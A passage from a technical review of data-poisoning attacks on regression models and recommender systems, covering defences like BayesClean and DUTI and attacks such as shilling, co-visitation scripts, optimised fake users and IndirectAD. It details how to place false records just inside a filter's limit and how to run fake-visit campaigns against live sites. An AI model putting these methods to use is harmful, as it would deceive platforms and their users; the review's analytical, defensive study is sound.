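where $s^2$ is the noise in the responses, estimated from the data, and $S$ describes how uncertain the model is about its weights. BayesClean accepts a record if its response lies within half a standard deviation of $\mu(x)$. It flags records between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations for inspection and rejects those further away. In the experiments nobody inspected the flagged records, and BayesClean discarded them too. These limits were the same for every data set and poisoning rate.

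False records that conflict with the clean ones inflate $s^2$, so the accepted band widens as more of them are added. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think this makes the predicted uncertainty a more reliable guide than the error alone when the poisoning rate is high.

In the synthetic example, BayesClean still filtered out the false points at poisoning rates of 24% and 30%. On the real data with linear models, its gain was steadier than those of TRIM, SEVER and Proda, which did well at low rates and worse at high ones. Against the aggressive attack, BayesClean did about as well as they did at low rates. It beat most of them once the rate exceeded roughly 20 to 30%, including when the attack was stealthy. BayesClean can also filter the records with its linear model before a neural network is trained on them. It was competitive in most cases there and helped most against stealthy attacks at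 high rates, but many of the gains on networks were negative.

The comparison with Proda is not very informative, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran Proda with groups of five points to limit the running time. Proda needs groups of at least 14 points for the Boston data and 89 for the loans.

It is also unclear how much of BayesClean's advantage comes from the Bayesian part. With thousands of records, the weights are well determined, and the term $x^\top S\,x$ adds on average only about 3% to the noise variance on the loan data and less than 6% on the Boston data. The accepted band is therefore almost equally wide everywhere, and BayesClean is close to a single round of discarding points with large residuals. If residuals follow a normal distribution, about 62% of the records in a clean data set lie more than half a standard deviation from the prediction and would be discarded. BayesClean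 may do well at high poisoning rates partly because it discards so much, and TRIM was not tested with a similar share of records removed.

The published rule also has a smaller problem. It compares the size of the response, $|y|$, with $|\mu+c\sqrt{v}|$, where $c$ is the limit, instead of using the response's distance from the prediction. If the prediction is −1, the standard deviation is 1 and the limit is 0.5, the printed rule would not accept a response of −1, even though it equals the prediction. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying description refers to distance from the predicted mean. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their results are for a different method from the one described.

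### DUTI and trusted records

The other defence that did well at high rates was DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), from Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*. It needs a small set of records that an expert has verified, too few to train a good model on their own. DUTI looks for the smallest changes to the training responses that would make the trained model agree with the trusted records. With $m$ trusted records $(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)$ and a proposed change $\delta_i$ to each training response, it solves

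$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\big(f_\delta(\tilde x_j)-\tilde y_j\big)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\delta(x_i)-y_i-\delta_i\big)^2+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

where $f_\delta$ is the model trained on the changed responses. The first term measures disagreement with the trusted records, each weighted by the expert's confidence $c_j$. The second term requires the changed data to be consistent with the model. The third keeps most of the changes at exactly zero, as LASSO does with weights. DUTI flags every record with a non-zero change as suspect, and the change itself suggests the correct response. It starts with a large $\gamma$ and halves it until it has flagged more records than the expert is willing to check.

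This is a bilevel problem, and Zhang and colleagues solve it with the method that Mei and Zhu used for attacks.

DUTI can find false records that agree with each other, which residual-based filters tend to miss. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 points along a sine wave and turned one of its peaks upside down by flipping 24 responses. They then gave DUTI three trusted points, all near one side of the flipped peak. DUTI flagged false responses across the whole peak, and its suggested corrections closely followed the true curve. Two simpler methods, one based on each point's influence and the other on its distance from the trusted points, missed about half the false responses. This was their only regression test; the others used classifiers.

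Zhang and colleagues also describe cases where DUTI flags correct records. The model can mispredict a trusted record because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship, because the training data include few similar records, or because it has overfitted. The remedy is a better model or more data.

In the 2026 tests of linear regression, DUTI performed well on every data set except Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records for a model with 14 coefficients. On the other three data sets, it had more trusted records than coefficients. Eight records are also too few to detect a small shift, because their average residual varies by about $0.35\,\sigma$ by chance, which is more than the $0.30\,\sigma$ shift in the calculated example. With the 296 trusted records of the appliance data, the chance variation is about $0.06\,\sigma$.

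The set-up may also have helped DUTI by drawing its trusted records from the validation set on which the attacker was maximising the damage. The damage was therefore likely to show in those records. An attacker who knew which records the victim trusted could try to leave the model's predictions for them unchanged.

### Attackers who know less, or more

The attacker in these experiments places the false points using the clean line and its residual spread, both computed from the victim's training data. An outsider would have to estimate them from similar records. This may not weaken the attack much, since most of Jagielski and colleagues' attacks lost little effectiveness with substitute data, but nobody appears to have tested this for stealthy attacks.

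BayesClean's clearest gains come at poisoning rates above 20 to 30%. Such rates are plausible for a fleet of identical sensors but less so for the loan, heart-disease and housing records in these tests.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test an attack adapted to BayesClean, either in their main experiments or in the appendices. This matters because the attack they did test happens to be easier for BayesClean to detect. The attack's risk term draws false points to a distance of $\sigma$ from the clean line, about twice BayesClean's limit. No reply to the study or independent replication appears to be public.

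In the calculated example, BayesClean removes every false record for this reason. The fitted line still hardly comes back down, because BayesClean also discards more genuine records below the line than above it. An attacker who knew the limit could place the same 30% of false records only $0.6\,\sigma$ above the true line. The fitted line would then end up $0.18\,\sigma$ too high without a defence, but $0.41\,\sigma$ too high with BayesClean, which would accept all the false records and discard most of the genuine ones.

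## Fake users in random-walk recommenders

An attacker who poisons a regression model does less damage if they keep the false records close to the genuine ones. An attack on a recommender, however, depends on fake users resembling real ones, because fake users usually affect real users' recommendations through shared items.

### Attacks that follow a fixed rule

The first attacks, known as shilling, targeted recommenders that predict a person's rating from the ratings of the most similar users. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 1. The genuine user most similar to Alice gave a book 0, so the recommender predicts 0 for Alice. The book's author then adds five profiles that copy existing ones but give the book 1. One of them matches Alice exactly, so her predicted rating rises to 1. Few attackers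 could copy profiles this precisely, so researchers next studied attacks that needed only summary statistics.

In a random attack, each fake user gives the target item the top rating and rates randomly chosen filler items, with ratings drawn from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of all ratings in the system. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1 for film ratings. Their fake users rated every film, because the recommenders under attack gave little weight to users with few ratings in common.

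An average attack draws each filler rating from a distribution around that item's own mean rating. The attacker must know these means, but many sites display them. Burke and colleagues note that Lam and Riedl found this attack significantly more effective than the random attack.

A bandwagon attack includes some popular items among the fillers to connect each fake user with many people. Fang and colleagues tested a variant in which one filler in ten had a very high average rating, such as 5 out of 5, and the rest were chosen at random. A perfect average is most likely for an item with few ratings, so this variant may understate the effect of fillers that many people have rated.

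The co-visitation attack targets services that recommend items people often view together. A script repeatedly opens the target item and another item, called an anchor, in the same browser session until the target appears in the anchor's list of related items. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai calculate how many visits each anchor needs and choose the anchors that expose the target to the most people with a fixed total number of visits.

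Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that defenders can detect an attack that follows fixed rules once they have worked out its pattern. The random, average and bandwagon rules also don't depend on how the target system computes its recommendations, and the co-visitation attack fits only one kind of recommender. Fang and colleagues therefore designed an attack specifically for random-walk recommenders.

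### How the random walk ranks items

To recommend items to user $u$, the recommender uses a random walk on the network of users and items. The walk starts at $u$. At each step it returns to $u$ with probability $\alpha$, called the restart probability, and otherwise follows a random edge, with higher-rated edges more likely to be chosen. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. The recommender lists the $N$ highest-scoring items that $u$ has not yet rated.

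If $r_{xy}$ is the rating on the edge between nodes $x$ and $y$, the probability of stepping from $x$ to $y$ is

$$Q_{xy}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sum_z r_{xz}}$$

and the list of scores $p_u$ solves

$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q^\top p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

where $e_u$ is 1 at $u$ and 0 everywhere else. The recommender starts from any set of probabilities and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the scores stop changing. Graph neural networks, covered in the next section, also pass information along these edges but learn how to combine it.

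Suppose all ratings are equal and the restart probability is 0.3, the value Fang and colleagues use. User $u$ has rated item A, and user $w$ has rated A and B. An attacker adds $k$ fake users who each rate A and the target item T. The walker can then go from A to B through $w$, or from A to T through any fake user.

Let $a$ be A's score divided by the number of users who rated A. User $w$ receives $0.7a$ from A and $0.7\,p_B$ from B, and passes half of its own score on to B, multiplied by 0.7:

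$$p_w=0.7\,(a+p_B),\qquad p_B=0.35\,p_w$$

These equations give $p_B=0.325\,a$. Each fake user satisfies the same equations, with an equal share of T's score replacing B's score, so each contributes $0.325\,a$ to the target T. Therefore $p_T=k\,p_B$.

| Fake users | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
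| 10 | 0.317 | 0.009 | 0.086 |

With one fake user, the target ties with B. With two, it has twice B's score, so a recommender that shows $u$ only one item now shows the target. The attack also lowers B's score, because the fake users make the walker less likely to reach $w$.

If $m$ genuine users had each rated only A and B, B's score would be $m$ times as large relative to $a$, and the attacker would need more than $m$ fake users to overtake it.

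Fang and colleagues print the equation with $Q$ instead of its transpose $Q^\top$. Each row of $Q$ sums to 1, so the printed version replaces each node's score with an average of its neighbours' scores, and the results are not probabilities. In the example with two fake users, the scores of all seven nodes would add up to 0.61. B and the target would also tie no matter how many fake users the attacker added, because the printed version in effect divides each item's correct score by the sum of its ratings. This would favour obscure items, but in the experiments they almost never appeared in anyone's recommendations before the attack, which suggests that the software used the correct version.

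### Choosing the fake users' ratings

Fang and colleagues add fake users one at a time instead of optimising them all together. For each new fake user, the attacker chooses the best ratings it can find, given the genuine users and the fake ones already in the system.

The hit ratio itself is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps. A small change in a rating usually leaves everyone's list the same, so the attacker has no slope to follow. Fang and colleagues replace the hit ratio with a smooth loss. For every user $u$ in the set $S$ of genuine users who have not rated the target $t$, and every item $i$ in that user's current list $L_u$, the loss compares the two scores:

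$$\ell=\sum_{u\in S}\;\sum_{i\in L_u}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{ui}-p_{ut})/b}}$$

Here $p_{ui}$ and $p_{ut}$ are the scores of item $i$ and the target for user $u$. Each term is close to 1 if item $i$ is well ahead of the target, 0.5 if they tie, and close to 0 if the target is well ahead. The width $b$ sets how quickly the term changes with the gap between the scores. With $b=0.01$, as in the experiments, the term for item B in the example is 0.997 without fake users, 0.5 with one and 0.064 with two. The loss keeps falling as the target climbs within a list, so it favours a high position as well as a place in the top ten.

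Ratings have to be whole numbers, which also rules out a gradient. The attack therefore treats the new fake user's ratings as continuous weights $s$ between 0 and 5, one for every item, and solves

$$\min_{s}\;\|s\|_2^2+\lambda\,\ell$$

The first term discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ balances it against the loss.

To follow the gradient, the attacker needs to know how each person's scores respond to a small change in a weight $s_j$. Differentiating the equation for the random walk gives

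$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial s_j}=(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\partial Q^\top}{\partial s_j}\,p_u+Q^\top\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial s_j}\right)$$

The unknown derivative appears on both sides of the equation, so the attacker solves for it by repeated substitution, as with the scores. The attacker then adjusts the weights by projected gradient descent, moving them against the gradient in small steps and keeping them between 0 and 5, much as the regression attacks did with their false points.

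The attack uses the final weights only to choose the filler items. The fake user gives the target the top rating and also rates the $n$ items with the largest weights, where $n$ is ten by default. As in the average attack, each filler rating is drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the item's genuine ratings, then rounded to a whole number.

Choosing the ten filler items by largest weight is only approximate. As in ridge regression, a squared penalty shrinks weights without setting them to zero, so the solution may spread small weights over many items. The ten items with the largest weights may not be the best set of ten, so a better search might do more damage.

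In a random-walk recommender, a filler rating only sets the weight of the edge between the fake user and the filler item. Raising the rating sends the walker from the filler to the fake user more often, but also sends it back to the fillers more often instead of on to the target. With ten fillers, these effects nearly cancel. On data like those in the experiments, changing all ten ratings from 3 to 5 alters the chance of going from a typical filler through the fake user to the target by about 5% or less. Fang and colleagues say that realistic filler ratings help the attack by making a fake user similar to more people, but this applies only to recommenders that compare users' ratings, which the random walk does not do. Realistic ratings therefore weaken the attack little, and their main benefit is probably to make detection harder.

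### Results on films and videos

Fang and colleagues ran the attacks on the film ratings described earlier (MovieLens 100K, 943 users) and the Amazon video ratings (5,073 users). In the main tests, the attacker had white-box knowledge and so knew the restart probability. The table below gives HR@10, averaged over ten randomly chosen unpopular target items with at most five ratings each. Before the attacks, HR@10 was 0 for the films and 0.0001 for the videos.

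| Data set | Attack | 0.5% fake users | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Random, average or bandwagon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Films | Co-visitation | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 |
| Films | Optimised | 0.0005 | 0.0042 | 0.0104 | 0.0131 |
| Videos | Random | 0.0137 | 0.0317 | 0.1323 | 0.2500 |
| Videos | Average | 0.0148 | 0.0323 | 0.1358 | 0.2554 |
| Videos | Bandwagon | 0.0130 | 0.0314 | 0.1305 | 0.2481 |
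| Videos | Co-visitation | 0.0135 | 0.0313 | 0.1333 | 0.2579 |
| Videos | Optimised | 0.0285 | 0.0576 | 0.1727 | 0.2845 |

On the video data, 1% means about 51 fake accounts. The optimised attack put an unpopular video on the lists of about 290 people, while the random attack reached about 160. Fang and colleagues describe the optimised result as an increase of around 580 times, but this multiple is not very informative because the baseline, 0.0001, is a rounded figure close to zero. It is more useful to compare the result with the average video, which must have an HR@10 of 10/10,843, or about 0.0009, because every user receives ten recommendations. The optimised attack gave an unpopular video about 60 times that exposure.

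The optimised attack was the only one that worked with 1% fake users, but its practical effect was small. On the film data, its nine fake accounts put the target on about four people's lists, for a hit ratio of 0.0042, still below the film average of 0.0059. Even with 5% fake users, an unpopular film reached only about twice the average exposure.

Fang and colleagues also report that unpopular items gain more than randomly chosen ones. This is true of relative gains, since unpopular items start from almost zero, but the absolute gains were about the same. With 1% fake users on the video data, HR@10 rose by 0.061 for random items and 0.058 for unpopular ones. Lam and Riedl suggested in 2004 that items with few ratings would be easier to manipulate, and these results support that only in relative terms.

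The random and average attacks differ only in how they set the filler ratings, and their results here are nearly the same, which fits the way the random walk uses ratings. Knowing each item's average rating gave attackers a clear advantage against Lam and Riedl's recommenders, which compare ratings to find similar users or items, but almost none against the random walk.

The optimised attack also pushed items closer to the top of the list. In tests with randomly chosen targets and 3% fake users, it made the target the first recommendation for 6.7% of video users, compared with 4.8% under the best simple attack. On the film data, its hit ratio was about nine times that of the best simple attack for lists of five items, but about twice as high for lists of twenty. Fang and colleagues attribute this to their loss function, which rewards a high rank.

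### Why sparse data are easier to attack

Every attack did better on the video data, where the ratings table is sparser. Fang and colleagues suspect sparsity is the reason, because a fake user can more easily resemble many people when each has rated few items.

The random walk suggests a more specific reason. An average film has 59 ratings, and an average video has 4.5. If an attacker uses an average item as a filler and all ratings are equal, the walker moves from it to a given fake user about once in 60 times on the film data and once in 5.5 on the video data. Rival items are also weaker in the video data. In the worked example, the attacker needed more fake users than there were genuine people linking A to B. Two popular films may share dozens of raters, while two videos with four or five ratings each share few or none.

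Sparsity is probably not the whole explanation, since the comparison between the data sets is uneven. Attack size is a percentage of users, but film users rate far more items than video users do. Each fake user contributes 11 ratings, so a 1% attack makes up about 0.1% of the film ratings and 1.1% of the video ratings. Fang and colleagues did not run the fairer test of deleting genuine film ratings at random and repeating the attack with the same share of fake ratings.

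As each fake user rated more filler items, the hit ratio fell on the film data but rose and then fluctuated on the video data. Fang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but a likely one is that extra fillers reach more people and dilute each fake user's link to the target. The average film user has rated 106 films and has a 99.7% chance of sharing a randomly chosen filler with at least one of nine fake users, so more fillers mostly dilute the attack. On the video data, most people share no filler with any fake user in a small attack, so extra fillers can still reach new people.

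The same difference helps explain why the optimised attack lost most of its lead on the video data. With 0.5% fake users, its hit ratio for unpopular items was about twice that of the random attack, but with 5% it was only 14% higher. The optimised attack reached about 5.7 genuine users per fake one at every attack size, so it had not run out of good fillers, but the random attack improved from 2.7 to 5.0.

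Fang and colleagues give no reason for this improvement. The worked example suggests a possible reason, since the target item only tied with its rival when there was one fake user but beat it when there were two. When fillers are random, a small attack leaves most people with too few links to the fake users for the target to reach their lists. For example, with random fillers, a video user with ten ratings has about an 8% chance of sharing items with the fake users at least twice if there are 1% fake users, and a 68% chance if there are 5%. The random attack needs enough fake users to get by chance the useful links that the optimised attack arranges from the start.

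For randomly chosen targets in the film data, the optimised attack's lead grew instead, from 2.3 times the hit ratio of the best simple attack at 1% to 3.2 times at 5%. Random fillers already reach nearly everyone in this data, but each link is weak because it runs through films with many other raters, so choosing the right fillers still matters at 5%.

### When the victim uses matrix factorisation

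The attacker may not know how the victim makes its recommendations. Fang and colleagues first tested a grey-box attacker who assumed a restart probability of 0.3 while the victim's actual value varied. The hit ratio was highest when the guess was correct and fell as the victim's value moved away from 0.3. They say the attack still did much better than the others, but they compare it with the other attacks' results at a restart probability of 0.3. The simple attacks may also do better or worse at other values.

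For a black-box test, they inserted the same kinds of fake users into a recommender that uses matrix factorisation. This method gives each user $i$ a short list of numbers $a_i$ and each item $j$ a list $c_j$ of the same length, then predicts the rating as $a_i^\top c_j$. The numbers might reflect how much action a film has and how much a user likes action, although the method learns them without such labels. Fitting minimises the squared error on the known ratings plus a penalty on large numbers.

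Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, had already designed an attack for this type of recommender. Their attack uses the conditions that the fitted model satisfies. For an item $j$, the condition can be written as

$$c_j=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i a_i a_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_i r_{ij}\,a_i$$

where both sums run over the users who rated the item, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. This is a ridge regression, with the users' numbers as features and their ratings as responses. A fake rating acts as a false point in that regression. If an item has few genuine ratings, the matrix in brackets is small, and one more rating can change $c_j$ a great deal.

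Li, Wang and colleagues differentiate these conditions to estimate how each fake rating changes the predictions, treating the genuine users' numbers as fixed. The attacker chooses each fake user's items at random and then adjusts the ratings by projected gradient ascent. The method covers availability attacks, targeted attacks and weighted mixes of the two. With a negative weight on the availability part, the attacker promotes an item while changing other predictions as little as possible, to avoid attention.

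A second version of the attack makes the fake users look more normal. It starts with ratings drawn using each item's real mean and spread, then follows the gradient with random noise added and a penalty for moving away from those means. On the MovieLens data set of 20 million ratings, a statistical test could distinguish the items rated by the first kind of fake user from those rated by real people ($p<0.05$), but it could not do so for the second kind ($p$ about 0.7). The second attack did slightly less damage than the first, and both did more than fake users with random items and ratings. Passing one test is weak evidence that the fake users are undetectable, because a defender could examine other features of the accounts. The attacker also knows the algorithm, its settings and all the ratings.

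Fang and colleagues' attacker knows the ratings but optimises the fake users against a random-walk recommender. The attack was tested against matrix factorisation by measuring HR@10 for randomly chosen target items.

| Data set | Attack | 0.5% fake users | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | None | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| Films | Random | 0.0116 | 0.0125 | 0.0144 | 0.0198 |
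| Films | Optimised for the random walk | 0.0116 | 0.0124 | 0.0169 | 0.0226 |
| Videos | None | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Videos | Random | 0.0336 | 0.4142 | 0.5771 | 0.5884 |
| Videos | Optimised for the random walk | 0.0340 | 0.4158 | 0.5767 | 0.5852 |

On the video data, the optimised attack had no advantage over random fillers and did slightly worse at attack sizes of 3% and 5%. On the film data, it beat them by 14% to 17% at the two largest attack sizes, a difference of only two or three of the 943 users.

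The main reason is probably that filler items matter much less in matrix factorisation than in a random walk, where they are the only route from a person to the target. Matrix factorisation predicts the target's rating using a regression on the target's own ratings. A typical video has four or five genuine ratings, and a 1% attack adds about 51 top ratings, which largely determine the fit whatever else the fake users have rated. The fillers affect only the numbers that the model assigns to the fake users, and an optimiser designed for random walks does not choose fillers for their effect on those numbers.

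This would also explain the sudden jump on the video data, where doubling the fake users from 0.5% to 1% raised the hit ratio from 0.03 to 0.41. Everyone's prediction for the target depends on the same list $c_j$, so if many people have similar preferences in the model, their predictions can pass the score needed for the top ten at about the same time.

Fang and colleagues similarly attribute the large effect to the fake users giving the target a dense set of ratings, and note that matrix factorisation works better on dense data. A recommender that showed an item to over 40% of users because of 51 accounts may have been too poorly suited to these data for a company to use, so the result could exaggerate the danger to a working service.

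The test also does not show that optimisation is useless against matrix factorisation, because the attacker had optimised for a different system. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) presents an attack designed for recommendation lists produced by matrix factorisation. The attack identifies the genuine users who most influence recommendations of the target item, and the paper reports that the attack outperforms earlier ones.

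### Tests on working websites

Fang and colleagues tested the random-walk attack only on stored ratings and listed a trial on a real graph-based recommender as future work. Yang, Gong and Cai tested their co-visitation attack on live websites, but kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

A co-visitation recommender counts how often people view two items together and divides by a function of the items' view counts. According to a Google paper that Yang and colleagues cite, YouTube divided by the product of the two counts, which favours videos with few views. Suppose the last item on an anchor video's list has 2,000 views, 50 of them shared with the anchor. A new video with 500 views and none in common with the anchor can overtake it with 13 fake joint visits, because $13/513$ is larger than $50/2000$. YouTube also excluded videos below a minimum number of views, so the attacker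 might need extra visits to qualify.

The researchers used one computer and a service for changing IP addresses that cost about $10 a month. Their script opened pairs of videos at irregular intervals and let each play for about three minutes. Within three weeks, it had placed 20 target videos on the related-video lists of more than 200 anchors each, on average. For each target, those anchors had more than 600,000 views in total. More than half of the chosen anchors showed the target. The attack also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, though on fewer lists. On Yelp, a target restaurant appeared on the lists of an average of more than 20 others.

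These results are stronger evidence of a practical risk than tests on stored ratings, because the websites' own defences were active. But they concern a simpler kind of recommender, and the companies have probably changed their systems since 2017. The researchers also counted how often the target appeared on lists, not how many people saw or clicked on it.

The attack depends partly on public view counts, which help the attacker estimate how many visits each anchor needs. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues replaced exact counts with ranges 2,000 views wide, and the attack lost about 40% of its effect.

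## Attacks on neural and generative recommenders

The random-walk recommender requires no training and only follows the edges of the graph. Like matrix factorisation, many newer recommenders learn a vector (a list of numbers) for every user and item. Fake users can influence such a system both through the false edges they add and through what the model learns from those edges.

### How a false edge spreads through a graph neural network

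A graph neural network updates each node's vector by mixing in its neighbours' vectors, and repeats this for a few rounds. In *LightGCN*, He, Li and colleagues (2020) removed nearly everything except this mixing from an earlier recommender. On average over three data sets, the simpler model recommended about 16% more of the held-out items that users had chosen.

LightGCN ignores star ratings. An edge only means that a user clicked on, bought or visited an item. In each round, the vectors change as follows:

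$$e_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{e_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}},\qquad e_i^{(k+1)}=\sum_{u\in N_i}\frac{e_u^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_i|\,|N_u|}}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ chose, $N_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$, and bars denote set size. The square roots stop the vectors from growing every round and give less weight to edges at nodes with many edges. The model learns only the starting vectors $e^{(0)}$. A node's final vector is the average of its vectors from all the rounds, and an item's score for a user is the dot product $e_u^\top e_i$ of their final vectors.

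After two rounds, a user's vector contains a share of the starting vector of everyone who chose one of the same items. For another user $v$, that share is

$$c_{v\to u}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_v|}}\sum_{i\in N_u\cap N_v}\frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

He et al. point out that $v$ influences $u$ more if they share many items, few other people chose those items, and $v$ chose few items overall. They offer this as a reason the recommendations are good, but the formula applies equally to fake users. On the film data from the previous section, a fake user with 11 items has about three times as much influence per shared film as an average user with 106.

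The fake user also chose the target item, so after the first round the target's vector includes the fake user's starting vector. The real user's vector and the target's vector now share a component, which raises their product. In the example from the previous section, user $u$ chose item A, user $w$ chose A and B, and $k$ fake users choose A and the target. If the model uses two rounds and the starting vectors are untrained, of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, the scores for $u$ are $1/(9(k+2))$ for B and $\sqrt{k}/(9(k+2))$ for the target.

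| Fake users | Score of B | Score of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.029 |

As in the random walk, the target ties with B with one fake user and beats it with two. But the ratio of their scores grows as $\sqrt{k}$, not as $k$ as it did in the random walk. The target's own score falls after the second fake user, because each new edge at A weakens the others there. An item connected to $u$ by a different path could then stay ahead, so an attacker gains little by repeating the same profile.

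During training, LightGCN adjusts the starting vectors to raise the score of each item a user chose above that of an item the user did not choose. Because a fake user's final vector contains A's starting vector, the fake user's choice of the target pulls the starting vectors of A and the target together. This tends to raise the target's score for everyone who chose A, since their final vectors also contain A's starting vector. The calculation above omits this effect of training, so it probably understates what a large attack can do.

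### Attacking through a surrogate model

*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) studies an attacker who trains a surrogate model on some or all of the platform's data and optimises fake users against that model.

The attacker needs to know how a change in the fake data $D_p$ would alter the attack's loss $\ell$ once the surrogate has trained on them and reached parameters $\theta^*$. This gradient has two terms:

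$$\frac{d\ell}{dD_p}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial D_p}+\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta^*}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dD_p}$$

The first term covers any direct appearance of the fake data in the predictions, and the second covers the data's effect through training. In matrix factorisation trained by gradient steps, the first term is zero because the prediction for a real user uses only the learned parameters, not the fake clicks. An attacker who left out the second term would conclude that fake clicks have no effect.

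Tang and colleagues report that earlier optimised attacks all ignored the second term of the gradient. Some avoided a zero gradient by using surrogates whose predictions contain the data directly. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues' attack on matrix factorisation held the users' latent factors fixed while it adjusted the fake ratings. Tang and colleagues also include Fang and colleagues' random-walk attack in their criticism, but it seems not to apply there because a random walk has no trained parameters.

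The correction is to save the surrogate's parameters after each training step and trace the effect of the fake data back through the steps, much as the stealthy regression attack does. Memory and computing time grow with the number of steps, so Tang and colleagues also tried tracing only the last few. On artificial data with 900 normal users, 100 fake users and 300 items, a white-box attack that traced all 100 steps put the target item on 57% of normal users' ten-item lists, compared with 37% when it traced only the last five. The attack hardly changed how well the system recommended other items.

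Tang and colleagues then designed a surrogate in which both gradient terms exist, a neural network that computes each item's vector from the list of users who chose it. Ignoring the training term still produced a working attack, but including it made the attack much stronger. Tracing every training step did not work best, and they suspect this is because a slightly inexact gradient helps the search escape poor local solutions.

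These results are weak evidence about real platforms because they come from an attack size of 11% on artificial data. Their main value is in showing that researchers who used the incomplete gradient had underestimated the threat. Tang and colleagues also warn that an attack that works on its surrogate model may fail against a different kind of model.

### Graph neural networks and contrastive training

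A survey by Wang and colleagues names two attacks designed mainly for graph neural recommenders, GOAT (2021) and GSPAttack (2022). GSPAttack tries to maximise how often the system recommends the target item by adjusting the fake profiles, using gradients traced back through the rounds of mixing. PoisonRec and CopyAttack, also in the survey, don't use such gradients. PoisonRec learns by trial and error which sequence of clicks promotes an item, and CopyAttack copies real people's profiles from one service to another.

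The way a model is trained also affects how easily an attacker can manipulate it. To learn more from sparse data, some recent recommenders add contrastive training, which makes the vectors of two slightly altered versions of the same user or item similar and pushes the vectors of different users or items apart. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) links this training to greater vulnerability. According to the survey, which several of the same researchers wrote, stronger contrastive training spreads the vectors evenly through the available space, which makes poisoning more effective.

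The survey does not explain why an even spread would help an attacker, but another attack it describes, PipAttack, suggests a reason. Under the usual pairwise training, the vectors of popular items cluster together, and PipAttack promotes an item by making its vector resemble those in the cluster. An unpopular target normally starts far from that cluster. If contrastive training breaks the cluster up, the target probably has less distance to cover before it outranks popular items on some users' lists. The vulnerability would then be a side effect of the even spread that designers usually want, since a model that concentrates on popular items serves people with unusual tastes badly.

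### IndirectAD

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tried to reduce the number of fake accounts an attacker needs. They write that earlier attacks typically required fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. But Fang and colleagues' attack already had a clear effect on sparse video data with 0.5%.

IndirectAD promotes a target item through a second item, called the trigger item, that is easier to promote. Suppose an attacker wants to sell an obscure brush to watercolour painters. Few of them would see the brush after a direct attack. A popular brand of watercolour paper is much easier to push onto their recommendation lists, so the attacker makes the fake users buy both the paper and the brush. A recommender that learns from items bought together then places the brush near the paper.

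The attacker first takes one optimisation step to promote each candidate item on the surrogate and chooses the item that improves most as the trigger. The attacker then gives every fake user both the trigger and the target item, and optimises the remaining choices to promote the two together, with equal weight. The weighting hardly mattered in one test, where the hit ratio stayed between 0.95% and 1.04% as the weight on the target went from 0.1 to 0.9. This suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from pairing the items.

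Mao and colleagues tested the attack on book and art-supply purchases from Amazon, video games from Steam, and a MovieLens set of a million film ratings. The surrogate was matrix factorisation in every test. The three victims were matrix factorisation and two autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress a list of choices into a few numbers and then reconstruct the list. ItemAE works from each item's list of users, and Mult-VAE from each user's list of items. The attacker saw half the users' data while the victim trained on all of it, to simulate an attacker who relies on an older public copy. This is a black-box attack with partial data, although one of the three victims was the same type of model as the surrogate.

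The table shows HR@20 for the intended audience before and after an attack with 0.05% fake users.

| Data set | Fake users | Matrix factorisation | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 5 | 0 → 0.38% | 0 → 0.10% | 0 → 0.48% |
| Art supplies | 4 | 0.01% → 0.03% | 0.02% → 0.02% | 0.08% → 0.17% |
| Games | 7 | 0 → 0.83% | 0 → 0.24% | 0 → 0.12% |
| Films | 1 | 5.82% → 6.20% | 5.57% → 5.99% | 7.04% → 7.25% |

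The comparison attack, by Tang and colleagues, had almost no effect at this size. Mao and colleagues calculate the 0.05% as a share of the half of the users that the attacker saw. The fake accounts are only about 0.02% of all users in each data set.

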